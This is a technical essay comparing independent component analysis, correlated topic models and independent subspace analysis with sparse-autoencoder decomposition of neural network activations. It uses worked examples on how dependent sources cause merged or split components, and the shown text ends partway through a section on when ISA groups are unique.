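# Lessons from correlated topic models and independent component analysis for decomposing neural network activations

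## What does it mean to decompose activations, and why do dependent sources cause trouble?

Blind source separation means recovering hidden signals from recordings that mix them, with little or no knowledge of how they were mixed. In the textbook case, two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, and the task is to recover each voice separately. Independent component analysis (ICA), whose basic theory dates mainly from the 1990s, is probably the most widely used method for this. Topic models, which followed in the early 2000s, similarly treat a document's words as coming from several subjects at once, and estimate what those subjects are and how much of each the document contains.

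When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or piece of a word). Individual entries are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. Decomposing the activations means writing each list as a weighted sum of fixed directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one property of the input, such as "is written in French". Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one.

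All these methods have trouble when the hidden quantities depend on one another, as they nearly always do in text. For example, an article about genetics is more likely than most to discuss disease. ICA and topic-model researchers had worked on this problem for years before SAEs became popular, so their diagnoses and fixes are an obvious place to look for help.

### One mixing model, three kinds of data

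The common starting point is the equation

x = As + ε

Here x is the list of observed numbers, s holds the values of the hidden sources, A is a matrix with one column aⱼ per source, and ε is noise. The equation expands to x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + ε, so each source adds its own direction aⱼ, scaled by sⱼ, to the observation. The analyst has many samples of x but doesn't know A or s. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, drop the noise term because they consider the noise-free problem difficult enough.

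| | Microphones | Documents | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation x | amplitude at each microphone at one instant | word frequencies in one document | one layer's activations on one token |
| Source value sⱼ | speaker j's signal at that instant | topic j's share of the document | strength of feature j |
| Column aⱼ | how strongly speaker j reaches each microphone | topic j's probability for every word in the vocabulary | feature j's direction |
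| Number of sources | same as the number of microphones, in the basic model | far fewer than the words in the vocabulary | probably more than the layer has dimensions |

The equation holds only approximately for documents. *A correlated topic model of Science* (Blei and Lafferty, 2007) describes a model in which each document has its own topic proportions. The model generates each word by picking a topic according to those proportions and then a word from that topic, so the equation holds for the expected word frequencies, and the actual counts scatter around them.

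It is less obvious that the equation should hold for activations, since a network is highly nonlinear. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the first two added up to roughly the activations for the third. Across only ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels did not beat the baseline (p ≈ 0.88). They also rely on a theorem that classification training makes a network represent the underlying variables up to a linear map. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, so it does not cover the last column of the table. Some features also need more than one direction. Days and months,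 for instance, appear as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Linearity is therefore a working assumption, with decent support for many features.

### Why a good fit settles so little

Suppose the rows of A are (2, 3) and (2, 1), an example matrix from Hyvärinen and Oja, and the two sources have the values 1 and 2. The observation is then (8, 4). A different matrix, with rows (2, 5) and (2, 3), gives the same observation when the source values are −1 and 2. The two matrices give identical observations for every sample if the new first source is always the old first source minus the old second, and the second source is unchanged. In general, As = (AM)(M⁻¹s) for any invertible matrix M, so there are infinitely many exact factorisations, and we cannot use reconstruction error to choose among them.

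Some of this freedom is harmless, such as reordering the sources or doubling one source while halving its column. A model is identifiable when the data determine the sources up to changes of this kind. Identifiability requires an extra assumption about the sources.

One could require the sources to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening, a linear transformation, gives data these properties, but it doesn't determine the sources uniquely because any rotation of whitened data is still white, as Hyvärinen (2013) points out in *Independent component analysis*. If the sources are Gaussian, the correct rotation can't be recovered, because the rotated sources have exactly the same distribution as the originals. ICA narrows down the rotation by assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian and fully statistically independent.

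Another option is to assume that the sources are never negative. This rules out the rival account above, in which a source had the value −1. But if the second source never exceeds the first, their difference is never negative, and the rival account also satisfies the assumption. So the assumption ruled out the wrong answer only because the sources were free to vary separately. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives an exact condition of this kind for one family of linear autoencoders with non-negative units. They recover the sources if and only if the source values are "tightly scattered", which roughly means that the values spread out widely enough relative to the mixing matrix.

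The usual assumption for activations is sparsity, meaning that only a few sources are active on any one sample. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) connects the uniqueness guarantees for non-negative sparse codes to the theory of nonlinear ICA, where the mixing need not be a matrix. The reason for assuming sparsity is in the last row of the table.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A layer with a few thousand dimensions may represent far more properties than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks did this when features were sparse, though the features interfered somewhat with each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. A set of directions is overcomplete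 if it has more directions than the space has dimensions, and the overcompleteness ratio is the number of directions divided by the number of dimensions.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two on/off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder treats a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. It fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently, the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. If the two instead share half their occurrences, so that both are on for 2.5% of inputs, it recovers only 47%, even though the features' directions are unchanged. Three features at 120° to one another in a plane have the same problem. Any one of them alone is recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish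 that from an input where all three are off.

An SAE estimates the directions and the feature values together. In the form that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use, with the symbols adapted to match the mixing model, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and the b terms are learned offsets. The entries of z are the latents, and the columns of W_dec form the dictionary. Training minimises

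‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of the latents and so discourages the SAE from using many at once. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents on each input. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

In terms of the mixing model, the dictionary is an estimate of A and the latents are an estimate of s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the template of classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images or audio. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the one real difference, which is that classical methods solve for the sparse code of each sample, whereas an SAE computes it in one pass through a nonlinear encoder. Dictionaries can be very large. Shi and colleagues list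 one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents ever fire. Researchers chose these sizes, so they are little evidence of how many features the models have.

Neither loss term refers to the network's true features, so whether the SAE's units match those features must be established separately. Shi and colleagues therefore reserve the word "latent" for the units. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formalizes the problem by considering two trained SAEs that explain the same activations, X = DZ + ε = D′Z′ + ε′, and derives conditions under which D and D′ must nearly agree. Even under those conditions, agreement between the two dictionaries does not establish that either matches the network's features.

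### Correlation, dependence and overlap

Three different relations between sources go by similar names, and a fix for one need not touch the others.

Correlation is a linear relation between source values. For example, in a collection of 100 articles, 20 might discuss both genetics and disease, 10 only genetics, 10 only disease, and 60 neither. Each subject appears in 30 articles, so if the two were independent, we would expect 9 articles to discuss both. Instead 20 do, and the correlation is about 0.52. A method that forces its outputs to be uncorrelated cannot return these two sources. It could return "genetics plus disease" and "genetics minus disease", which are uncorrelated in this example.

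Sources can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their covariance is zero, yet whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. According to Hyvärinen, the more common case in real recordings is a pair of signals that vary independently in sign but whose activity levels rise and fall together. For example, suppose each signal is an independent random sign multiplied by a shared activity level, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The signals are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated. The average product of the squares is 41, whereas it would be 25 if the signals were independent. Whitening doesn't remove this dependence, because it only removes correlations between the signals themselves.

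Geometric overlap, by contrast, depends on the columns of A, not on how often sources occur together. Suppose two independent sources, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these directions is 0.6, so measuring the activation along the first gives s₁ + 0.6s₂, and measuring it along the second gives 0.6s₁ + s₂. These measurements have a correlation of 0.88, although the sources are uncorrelated. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stresses that overlap also depends on the coordinates. In this example, stretching the plane can make the two directions perpendicular without changing the source values.

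Conversely, features can be correlated even when their directions don't overlap. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy data sets, two features have perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, but the second fires with probability 0.2 when the first is on and 0.1 when the first is off.

Trained networks tend to represent correlated features along overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which words, out of 10,000, occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Under tight compression or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), words that occur together ended up along overlapping directions, because the overlap then lets a word like "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle. Someone who finds two overlapping directions therefore cannot tell from the angle alone whether they overlap because of correlation in the data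 or because the network had too few dimensions to keep them apart.

### Merging and splitting

Merging means that one latent or topic mixes parts of several sources. *Modeling Science* (Blei, 2008) lists the top words of two topics from the journal *Science*. The genetics topic has "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic", and the disease topic has "disease", "host", "bacteria" and "diseases". A merged topic would have both "genome" and "bacteria" among its top words. In activations, a merged latent would have a direction somewhere between the genetics and disease directions.

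The 100 articles show why correlation encourages mixing. If the two sources have perpendicular directions of equal length and only one direction can be used to summarise them, the pure genetics direction captures half of the variance, while the direction halfway between the two captures 76%. If the subjects were independent, both choices would capture exactly half, so mixing would bring no gain. Small trained SAEs also mix correlated features. In a five-feature toy model with slightly too few latents allowed per input, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that latents took in a positive share of a positively correlated feature, a negative share of a negatively correlated one, and nothing at zero correlation. The shortage matters, though, because when Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE a latent for each of the two correlated features, it learned both correctly. They call merging under a shortage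 of latents "hedging".

Splitting means dividing one source among several latents or topics, and here the sparsity term can cause it. A correct two-latent dictionary for the 100 articles has 60 latent activations, two for each joint article and one for each article on only one of the subjects. Suppose we add a third latent for "genetics and disease together" and let the original two fire only when their subject appears alone. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the count falls to 40, and the L1 penalty falls from 60 to about 48 with dictionary columns of unit length. A ReLU encoder can easily compute this code, since the genetics latent only has to subtract the strength of disease. If the subjects were independent, the count would fall only to 51, so the reduction grows as the subjects co-occur more often.

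In the sparser code, no latent fires on all the genetics articles any more. Someone inspecting the "genetics" latent would find every example convincing but miss two-thirds of the genetics articles. In a related failure called absorption, a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. The joint latent is also a merger, so one dictionary can have both faults at once.

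Whether merged and split latents are faults depends on what the network does. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself store two correlated features as one, and that a dictionary that reproduces this would describe the network correctly even though it would disagree with any sensible list of topics. The same applies to splitting if the network keeps a separate direction for medical genetics. Reconstruction error and sparsity cannot show whether the merging or splitting comes from the network or only from the dictionary.

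## What does ICA recover when the sources are not independent?

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation whose outputs depend on one another as little as possible. Those outputs are the sources when the sources are independent. ICA also returns components when the sources are dependent, but how closely they match the true sources depends on the kind of dependence. Correlation causes the most predictable errors, because most ICA algorithms whiten the data before measuring non-Gaussianity, and whitening assumes that the sources are uncorrelated.

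### Centring, whitening, rotation

FastICA, one of the most widely used algorithms, first subtracts the mean from each measurement. It then whitens the data. Suppose the covariance matrix of x factorises as UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal axes and the diagonal of D holds the variances along them. The whitened data are

x̃ = UD^(−1/2)Uᵀx

This stretches or shrinks the cloud of samples along each axis until the variance is 1 in every direction. The mixing matrix changes too, to Ã = UD^(−1/2)UᵀA. Hyvärinen and Oja show in one line that Ã is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects:

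I = E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = Ã E[ssᵀ] Ãᵀ = ÃÃᵀ

Here E[·] is an average over samples. The last equality replaces E[ssᵀ], the covariance matrix of the sources, with the identity matrix. We can always rescale the sources to have unit variance, but the off-diagonal zeros require the sources to be uncorrelated. This assumption makes the problem smaller, because a general n × n matrix has n² unknown entries, while an orthogonal one has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. With two sources, only one angle is left to find.

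The last step finds that angle. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian outputs should be the unmixed sources. One measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3 for an output y with unit variance, which is zero for a Gaussian. If y = z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ with z₁² + z₂² = 1, then its kurtosis is z₁⁴k₁ + z₂⁴k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the kurtoses of the two sources. The absolute value is largest when y is one source alone. For example, a uniformly distributed source has a kurtosis of −1.2, while an equal mixture of two such sources has −0.6.

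A few outliers can dominate a fourth power, so FastICA often uses a different contrast (the function that the rotation maximises):

J(y) ∝ (E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. For large y, log cosh y grows only about as fast as |y|. To find a direction w, the algorithm repeats the update

w ← E[x̃ tanh(wᵀx̃)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀx̃)] w

and each time rescales w to length 1 and makes it perpendicular to the other directions. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, apply the same recipe, with some changes for stability, to language models.

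Comon also showed when the answer is correct. His proof, as described in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. In two dimensions, a wrong rotation mixes both sources into each output, so the outputs can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. The sources can therefore still be recovered when one is Gaussian, but when two are, the rotation in their plane can't be.

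The rule that at most one source can be Gaussian holds when there are no more sources than measurements. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) gives an exact condition for identifying A in the overcomplete case, where there are more sources than measurements. Even when A is known, the sources can't be recovered from it and x alone, because x = As has many solutions for s when A has more columns than rows.

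### Two sources with a correlation of 0.5

Suppose two unit-variance sources have a correlation of 0.5. We can draw each as an arrow of length 1, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. The sources are then 60° apart. Whitening forces the two outputs to be 90° apart, so they can't both line up with their sources. The closest pair of outputs splits the 30° difference equally. Each output is 15° from its own source and 75° from the other, so its correlations with them are cos 15° = 0.966 and cos 75° = 0.259.

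For a correlation ρ, the two numbers are ½(√(1+ρ) + √(1−ρ)) and ½(√(1+ρ) − √(1−ρ)):

| Correlation between the sources | Output's correlation with the right source | Output's correlation with the wrong source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.988 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.259 |
| 0.7 | 0.926 | 0.378 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.531 |

The recovered directions are also mixed, despite the high correlation of 0.966. At ρ = 0.5, ICA estimates the first source's column as 0.966a₁ + 0.259a₂, which is a merger in the sense of the previous section.

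More data doesn't help. With a million samples, the sampling error in an estimated correlation is below 0.001, but the 0.259 stays where it is, because it comes from the constraint and not from noise. In some cases the data contain no trace of the problem at all. Let the second source be s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.866e, where e is non-Gaussian and independent of s₁. Then

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = s₁(a₁ + 0.5a₂) + e(0.866a₂)

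Two independent sources, s₁ and e, would produce the same data, so by Comon's theorem ICA converges on those two. If s₁ is genetics and s₂ is disease, the second output is the part of disease that genetics doesn't predict, and the "genetics" direction includes half of the disease direction. We could prefer the original pair only if we knew more about the sources, such as that they are sparse.

The closest pair is also a best case, since FastICA picks the rotation by non-Gaussianity and cannot measure closeness to the sources. The 100 articles from the previous section, in which genetics and disease have a correlation of 0.52, show how much worse the result can be. The squared kurtoses of the two outputs add up to 1.5 for the uncorrelated pair closest to the sources, but to 4.9, the maximum over all rotations, for "genetics plus disease" and "genetics minus disease". The difference is strongly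 non-Gaussian because it is zero in 80 of the 100 articles. The log-cosh contrast also ranks the sum and difference above the closest pair. So ICA returns one output that has a correlation of 0.87 with each subject, and another that is the difference between them.

*Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* calls the constraint that outputs be uncorrelated "somewhat arbitrary". It splits the mutual information between the outputs, which is zero only when they are independent, into a correlation term and a non-Gaussianity term. Without the constraint, an algorithm could accept some correlation if that reduced the overall dependence. This would work for the 100 articles, because the mutual information between genetics and disease is 0.13 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), while that between their sum and difference is 0.50. It would not recover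 s₁ and s₂ in the equation above, because s₁ and e are already independent. *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* (Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, 2004) proposes estimating the dependence left between the outputs, partly to check how reliable they are. This check can expose a failure on data like the 100 articles, but not when the outputs are s₁ and e, since they have no remaining dependence.

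### Dependence without correlation

If the sources are uncorrelated, whitening is harmless, and ICA can fail only by finding the wrong rotation. It finds the right one in some cases but not in others.

The earlier pair of signals had independent random signs and a shared activity level of 1 or 3. Scaled to unit variance, each signal has a kurtosis of −1.36, and an equal mixture of the two has a kurtosis of 0.28. ICA recovers the true signals despite their dependence because their kurtosis is larger in absolute value. ICA fails when the two sources jointly take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each source has a kurtosis of −1, but a 45° rotation raises the absolute value to 2. The rotated outputs are two independent coin flips that account for the data perfectly.

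In a third case, two independent Gaussian signals are multiplied by the same activity level, again 1 or 3. Each resulting source has a kurtosis of 1.92, so neither is Gaussian, but the cloud of samples is circular and no rotation is better than any other. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources where knowing one does not change the expected value of another, which is a weaker condition than independence. Sufficiently general sources of this kind are still identifiable, but non-Gaussianity alone no longer guarantees it. The condition also implies zero correlation, so it doesn't cover the pair with a correlation of 0.5. Some later methods recover signals with a shared activity level as a group instead of separating them.

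### Sparsity or independence in brain imaging?

Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the ICA model does not hold, ICA outputs the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. These directions might still be useful. Researchers disagreed over whether finding them explains why ICA succeeds on functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small brain volumes called voxels. Most of this work treats each voxel as one sample, so a source is a map of activity across the brain, and its column in A is the map's time course.

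Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) point out in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that there is no physical reason for such maps to be independent. They argue that the popular algorithms FastICA and InfoMax succeed because the maps are sparse. Their simulations used 100 × 100 pixel images and two sources, each with a rectangular active area. Pixel values were around 2 inside the rectangle and around −1 outside it. They varied the overlap by shifting one rectangle, and the sources were independent at exactly one position. With medium rectangles, covering 15% and 20% of the image, both algorithms failed on one pair of independent sources but succeeded on dependent sources whose rectangles did not overlap. With small rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

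They then ran a similar test on three volunteers, who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The wedges were separate, overlapped by 40° (which makes them independent within the disk), or overlapped by more. The independent arrangement gave at best slightly better maps. Analyzing the whole brain instead of only the part that responds to the disk makes the active areas a smaller share of the total, and this helped more in most cases.

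Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They pointed out that changing the size of a rectangle also changes the distribution of the source. The medium and large rectangles gave two-peaked distributions with a kurtosis near zero, while the standard versions of both algorithms are designed for sources with one sharp peak and heavy tails. To test the effect of the distributions alone, they kept them the same but drew the sources independently every time. They averaged the results over 100 sets of sources, each with a random mixing matrix. They also added a version of InfoMax for flat distributions and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that handles both peaked and flat distributions. The last four columns give the separation error, which runs from 0 to 1 and is good below 0.1.

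| Active area | Kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax (peaked) | InfoMax (flat) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources at every size, so independent sources don't have to be sparse for ICA to work. This is strong evidence against the original reading of the medium rectangles. Daubechies and colleagues had themselves found that a more flexible algorithm separated the independent medium rectangles but did worse on the dependent ones.

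The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. Calhoun and colleagues count a source with a very large active area as the opposite of sparse, but so few of its pixels are background that swapping the labels "active" and "background" makes it sparse. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value one treats as zero.

Their sources were also all independent, so the new tests don't show how ICA copes with dependence. In the first study, both algorithms succeeded on small rectangles even when these overlapped heavily, but the sources were only weakly correlated because random background values fill more than 90% of those images. The stated distributions imply a correlation below 0.1 even if one rectangle lies entirely inside the other. According to the table of correlations above, whitening then introduces an error of at most about 0.05. The experiment supports the view that ICA tolerates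 weakly correlated sparse sources, but it doesn't test a correlation like 0.5.

Calhoun and colleagues seem to have the stronger case about what the algorithms select for, though "maximal independence" is too strong a description of algorithms that maximise a proxy for independence under a constraint. The algorithms recover sparse sources well because a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large is very non-Gaussian. How well more flexible algorithms work on fMRI data remains in dispute. Daubechies and colleagues wrote that the ones they tried did badly, while Calhoun and colleagues cite later work in which such algorithms beat FastICA and InfoMax.

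### Components that split as their number grows

An fMRI analyst must also choose the model order, which is the number of components to extract. A higher order generally gives more networks and a more detailed view of the brain, according to *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks*. One component at a low order can therefore split into several at a higher order.

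Part of the cause is a reduction step, usually done before the rotation, that keeps only the directions of largest variance. Suppose two brain regions have independent maps but very similar time courses, and the directions of those time courses have a dot product of 0.9. The data then have a variance of 1.9 along the direction the time courses share and 0.1 along their difference. At a low model order, the reduction step discards the difference, and the two maps come out as one merged component. At a higher order, it keeps both directions, and ICA can separate the regions. The sources in this example are independent, and their maps merge because the corresponding columns of A point in similar directions.

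In this example the higher setting is right, but in real data nobody knows how many sources there are. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* calls the number of components "an analytic choice" and reports results for 15, 40 and 100. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* found that 20 and 70 components gave the most informative networks among the settings it tried, but that the networks were interpretable at every setting. It recommends running several. So being able to interpret a component is only weak evidence that the number of components was right.

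*Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI* reports no consensus on how to choose the number of components, although a criterion based on stability under resampling performed better than the common statistical ones in its comparison. Brain researchers can also use anatomy as a guide. *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms*, a study of depression, used 75 components partly because high model orders give components that match known anatomical and functional divisions. Language model activations have no comparable map to check components against.

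### Materials that must add up to one

In hyperspectral remote sensing, the sources cannot be independent. A hyperspectral camera records the light from each patch of ground in many narrow wavelength bands. If a patch is 60% grass, 30% soil and 10% water, its spectrum is roughly the same weighted average of the spectra of those materials, which are called endmembers. This is the equation x = As + ε, with the fractions as sources. The fractions must sum to one, so a patch with more grass has less of something else.

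The constant sum alone fixes the average correlation between materials. If p materials have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations, the variance of their sum is zero only when each correlation is −1/(p − 1), which is −0.5 for three materials and −0.11 for ten. The constraint also removes a dimension. After centring, noise-free data with three materials lie in a plane, so whitening leaves two outputs for three sources. If one output matches grass perfectly, the other has a correlation of 0.87 with soil and −0.87 with water. With more materials the correlations are weaker, but ICA still has one fewer output than there are sources.

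Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias (2005), in *Does independent component analysis play a role in unmixing hyperspectral data?*, tested ICA on simulated and real images. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the data and minimised the mutual information between the outputs, so the result does not depend on a crude contrast such as kurtosis. ICA always got some endmembers wrong. They propose ranking the outputs by how likely each is to be correct, which helps an analyst decide what to discard but does not recover the missing materials. Other methods for the same images drop the independence assumption and use the geometry that arises because the shares of all materials in a pixel add up to one. Topic proportions in a document obey the same constraint.

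## What did independent subspace analysis change?

ICA requires every source to be independent of every other. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) sorts the sources into groups and requires only that the groups be independent. At a party, people in the same conversation react to one another, so their voices are dependent, but two conversations on opposite sides of the room are usually independent. Cardoso introduced the idea in 1998 under the name multidimensional ICA. One example used electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the fetus's heartbeat one.

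The mixing equation x = As stays the same. If a group holds two sources, we can replace them with two different combinations of themselves and adjust their columns of A to compensate, and the group is still independent of the others. So the data can determine at most the plane that the two columns span. This freedom also means that correlation inside a group does no harm, because some combinations of the two sources are uncorrelated and whitening can use those. The pair of sources with a correlation of 0.5, which ICA could not separate correctly, fits the ISA model if both are in the same group, but ISA recovers only their plane.

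### A plane without axes

Let t be an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, and let the two sources be cos t and sin t. They are uncorrelated, because the average of cos t · sin t is half the average of sin 2t, which is zero. But they are strongly dependent, because cos²t + sin²t = 1, so either one determines the other up to its sign.

If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the first output becomes

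cos t cos θ + sin t sin θ = cos(t − θ)

The angle t − θ is also uniform, so the rotated outputs have the same joint distribution as the originals. Excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane, and no other statistic could distinguish the original axes either.

The plane itself can still be identified. Suppose we add a third, independent source with a uniform distribution, whose kurtosis is −1.2. An output at angle φ to the plane has kurtosis −1.5 cos⁴φ − 1.2 sin⁴φ. The kurtosis is −1.5 everywhere in the plane, −1.2 along the third source and −0.675 halfway between. Non-Gaussianity therefore separates the plane from the third source, but it is constant within the plane.

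For some features, finding the plane is enough. If a network stores the days of the week as a circle, the plane is the feature and Monday is a position in it. But the plane for genetics and disease contains two directions with separate meanings, and ISA doesn't identify them.

### Grouping by joint activity

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, used groups to model complex cells. These are cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge or stripe of a certain orientation wherever it lies within a small area. Their model makes the probability of a group's values depend only on the group's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For K image patches and J groups, the log-likelihood is

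log L = Σₖ Σⱼ log p( Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} (wᵢᵀxₖ)² ) + K log |det W|

Here Sⱼ is the set of components in group j, and wᵢ is the filter that computes component i from a patch. After whitening, the filters are orthonormal and the last term is zero. One choice for the density is log p(r²) = −αr + β, where r is the norm and α and β are constants. Maximising the likelihood then means minimising the sum of the norms.

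A small example shows why this puts the right components together. Suppose four components are each active in 10 of 100 samples, with values of +1 or −1. The first two are always active together, and so are the last two, but the two pairs are independent and overlap in only one sample. Under the correct grouping, each group has a norm of √2 in 10 samples, and the norms of both groups sum to 28.3 across all samples. If we group one member of each pair with one member of the other, each group has a norm of 1 in 18 samples and √2 in one, and the sum rises to 38.8. The signs don't affect these sums, so the model groups components that are active at the same time, even when their values are uncorrelated.

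In a companion paper, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer reduced 16 × 16 pixel patches from wildlife photographs to 160 dimensions and fitted 40 groups of four filters. The filters in a group had nearly the same orientation and stripe width and lay close together, but their phases (the positions of their light and dark stripes) differed widely.

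If one filter responds to a striped pattern as cos t, where t is the pattern's phase, a filter shifted by a quarter of a cycle responds as sin t, so the pair traces the same circle as before. Each response changes as the stripes move, but the norm stays at 1, which indicates that the stripes are present regardless of their phase. The match with complex cells is a useful outside check, since the assumption of groups was the only information about those cells built into the model. But the researchers chose the group size, and it affected the result. Groups of four tolerated shifts much better than groups of two.

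### ICA first, grouping second

Without assuming a density that depends only on the norm, one can look for the rotation that minimises the mutual information between groups. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, write this quantity as a difference:

I(groups) = I(all components) − Σₘ I(components within group m)

ICA minimises the first term on the right. This suggests running ordinary ICA and then grouping its components so that as much of the remaining dependence as possible falls within the groups. Cardoso noticed early on that this shortcut often works, although nothing obvious guarantees it, since the rotation that minimises the first term might not minimise the difference.

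Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that the shortcut is valid if the sources in each group satisfy

H(Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ² H(sᵢ)

for all weights whose squares add up to one. H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The condition limits how low the entropy of any mixture within a group can be. The proof considers an arbitrary rotation W, whose outputs are yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ. The contributions of different groups to yᵢ are independent, and a standard result, the entropy power inequality, puts a lower bound on the entropy of their sum. The condition supplies the matching bound inside each group. Together they give

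H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² H(sⱼ)

The squared entries in each column of a rotation matrix add up to one, so summing over all the outputs gives Σ H(yᵢ) ≥ Σ H(sⱼ). Therefore, no rotation can score better on ICA's objective than the true coordinates, and an ICA solution only needs to be reordered.

A group satisfies the condition if its density is elliptically symmetric, meaning constant along ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A two-dimensional group also satisfies it if a quarter turn leaves its density unchanged and we choose its axes suitably. The circle satisfies the condition because its entropy is the same in every direction. ICA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes in the circle's plane, and grouping them recovers the plane.

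Genetics and disease in the 100 articles fail the test, even with a little noise added to give them a density. The two directions of lowest entropy in their plane are the subjects themselves. Because the subjects have a correlation of 0.52, these directions are 59° apart after whitening, but the theorem requires them to be perpendicular.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient, but the shortcut can also work when they aren't met. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, mixed 50 two-dimensional sources, each uniformly distributed over the shape of an English or Greek letter. These shapes don't meet the known conditions. With 30,000 samples, FastICA followed by a search over swaps between groups had an average error of 0.58%, on a scale where 100% is the worst possible. The search had the advantage of being given the group size,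 which was two for every group.

The choice of ICA algorithm can also matter. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis ran three algorithms 100 times each on mixtures of a two-dimensional source and a one-dimensional one. As expected, none recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax still found the right groups, but FastICA did not.

### When are the groups unique?

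If we combine two independent groups, the result is still independent of the rest. We could even combine everything into a single group, and then any data would satisfy the independence requirement. Theis avoids this by requiring each group to be irreducible, meaning that no linear transformation splits it into independent parts.

The earlier pair of sources that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is reducible, because a 45° rotation turns it into two independent coin flips. The circle is irreducible, because if two outputs from it were independent, every possible value of one would occur with every possible value of the other, which is impossible for points on a circle or ellipse.

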